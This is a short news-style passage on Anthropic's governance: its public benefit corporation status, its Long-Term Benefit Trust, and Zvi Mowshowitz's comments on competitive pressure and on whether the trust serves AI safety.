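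Mowshowitz emphasised competition as the commercial pressure on Anthropic. He said the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He listed its computing commitments separately and did not present them as the cause of its position on safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows it to put other aims ahead of profit. It has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose members have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields including AI safety. Existing trustees choose new ones, so suppliers have no say in who joins.

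Mowshowitz was less confident in the trust. He noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thought it looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.
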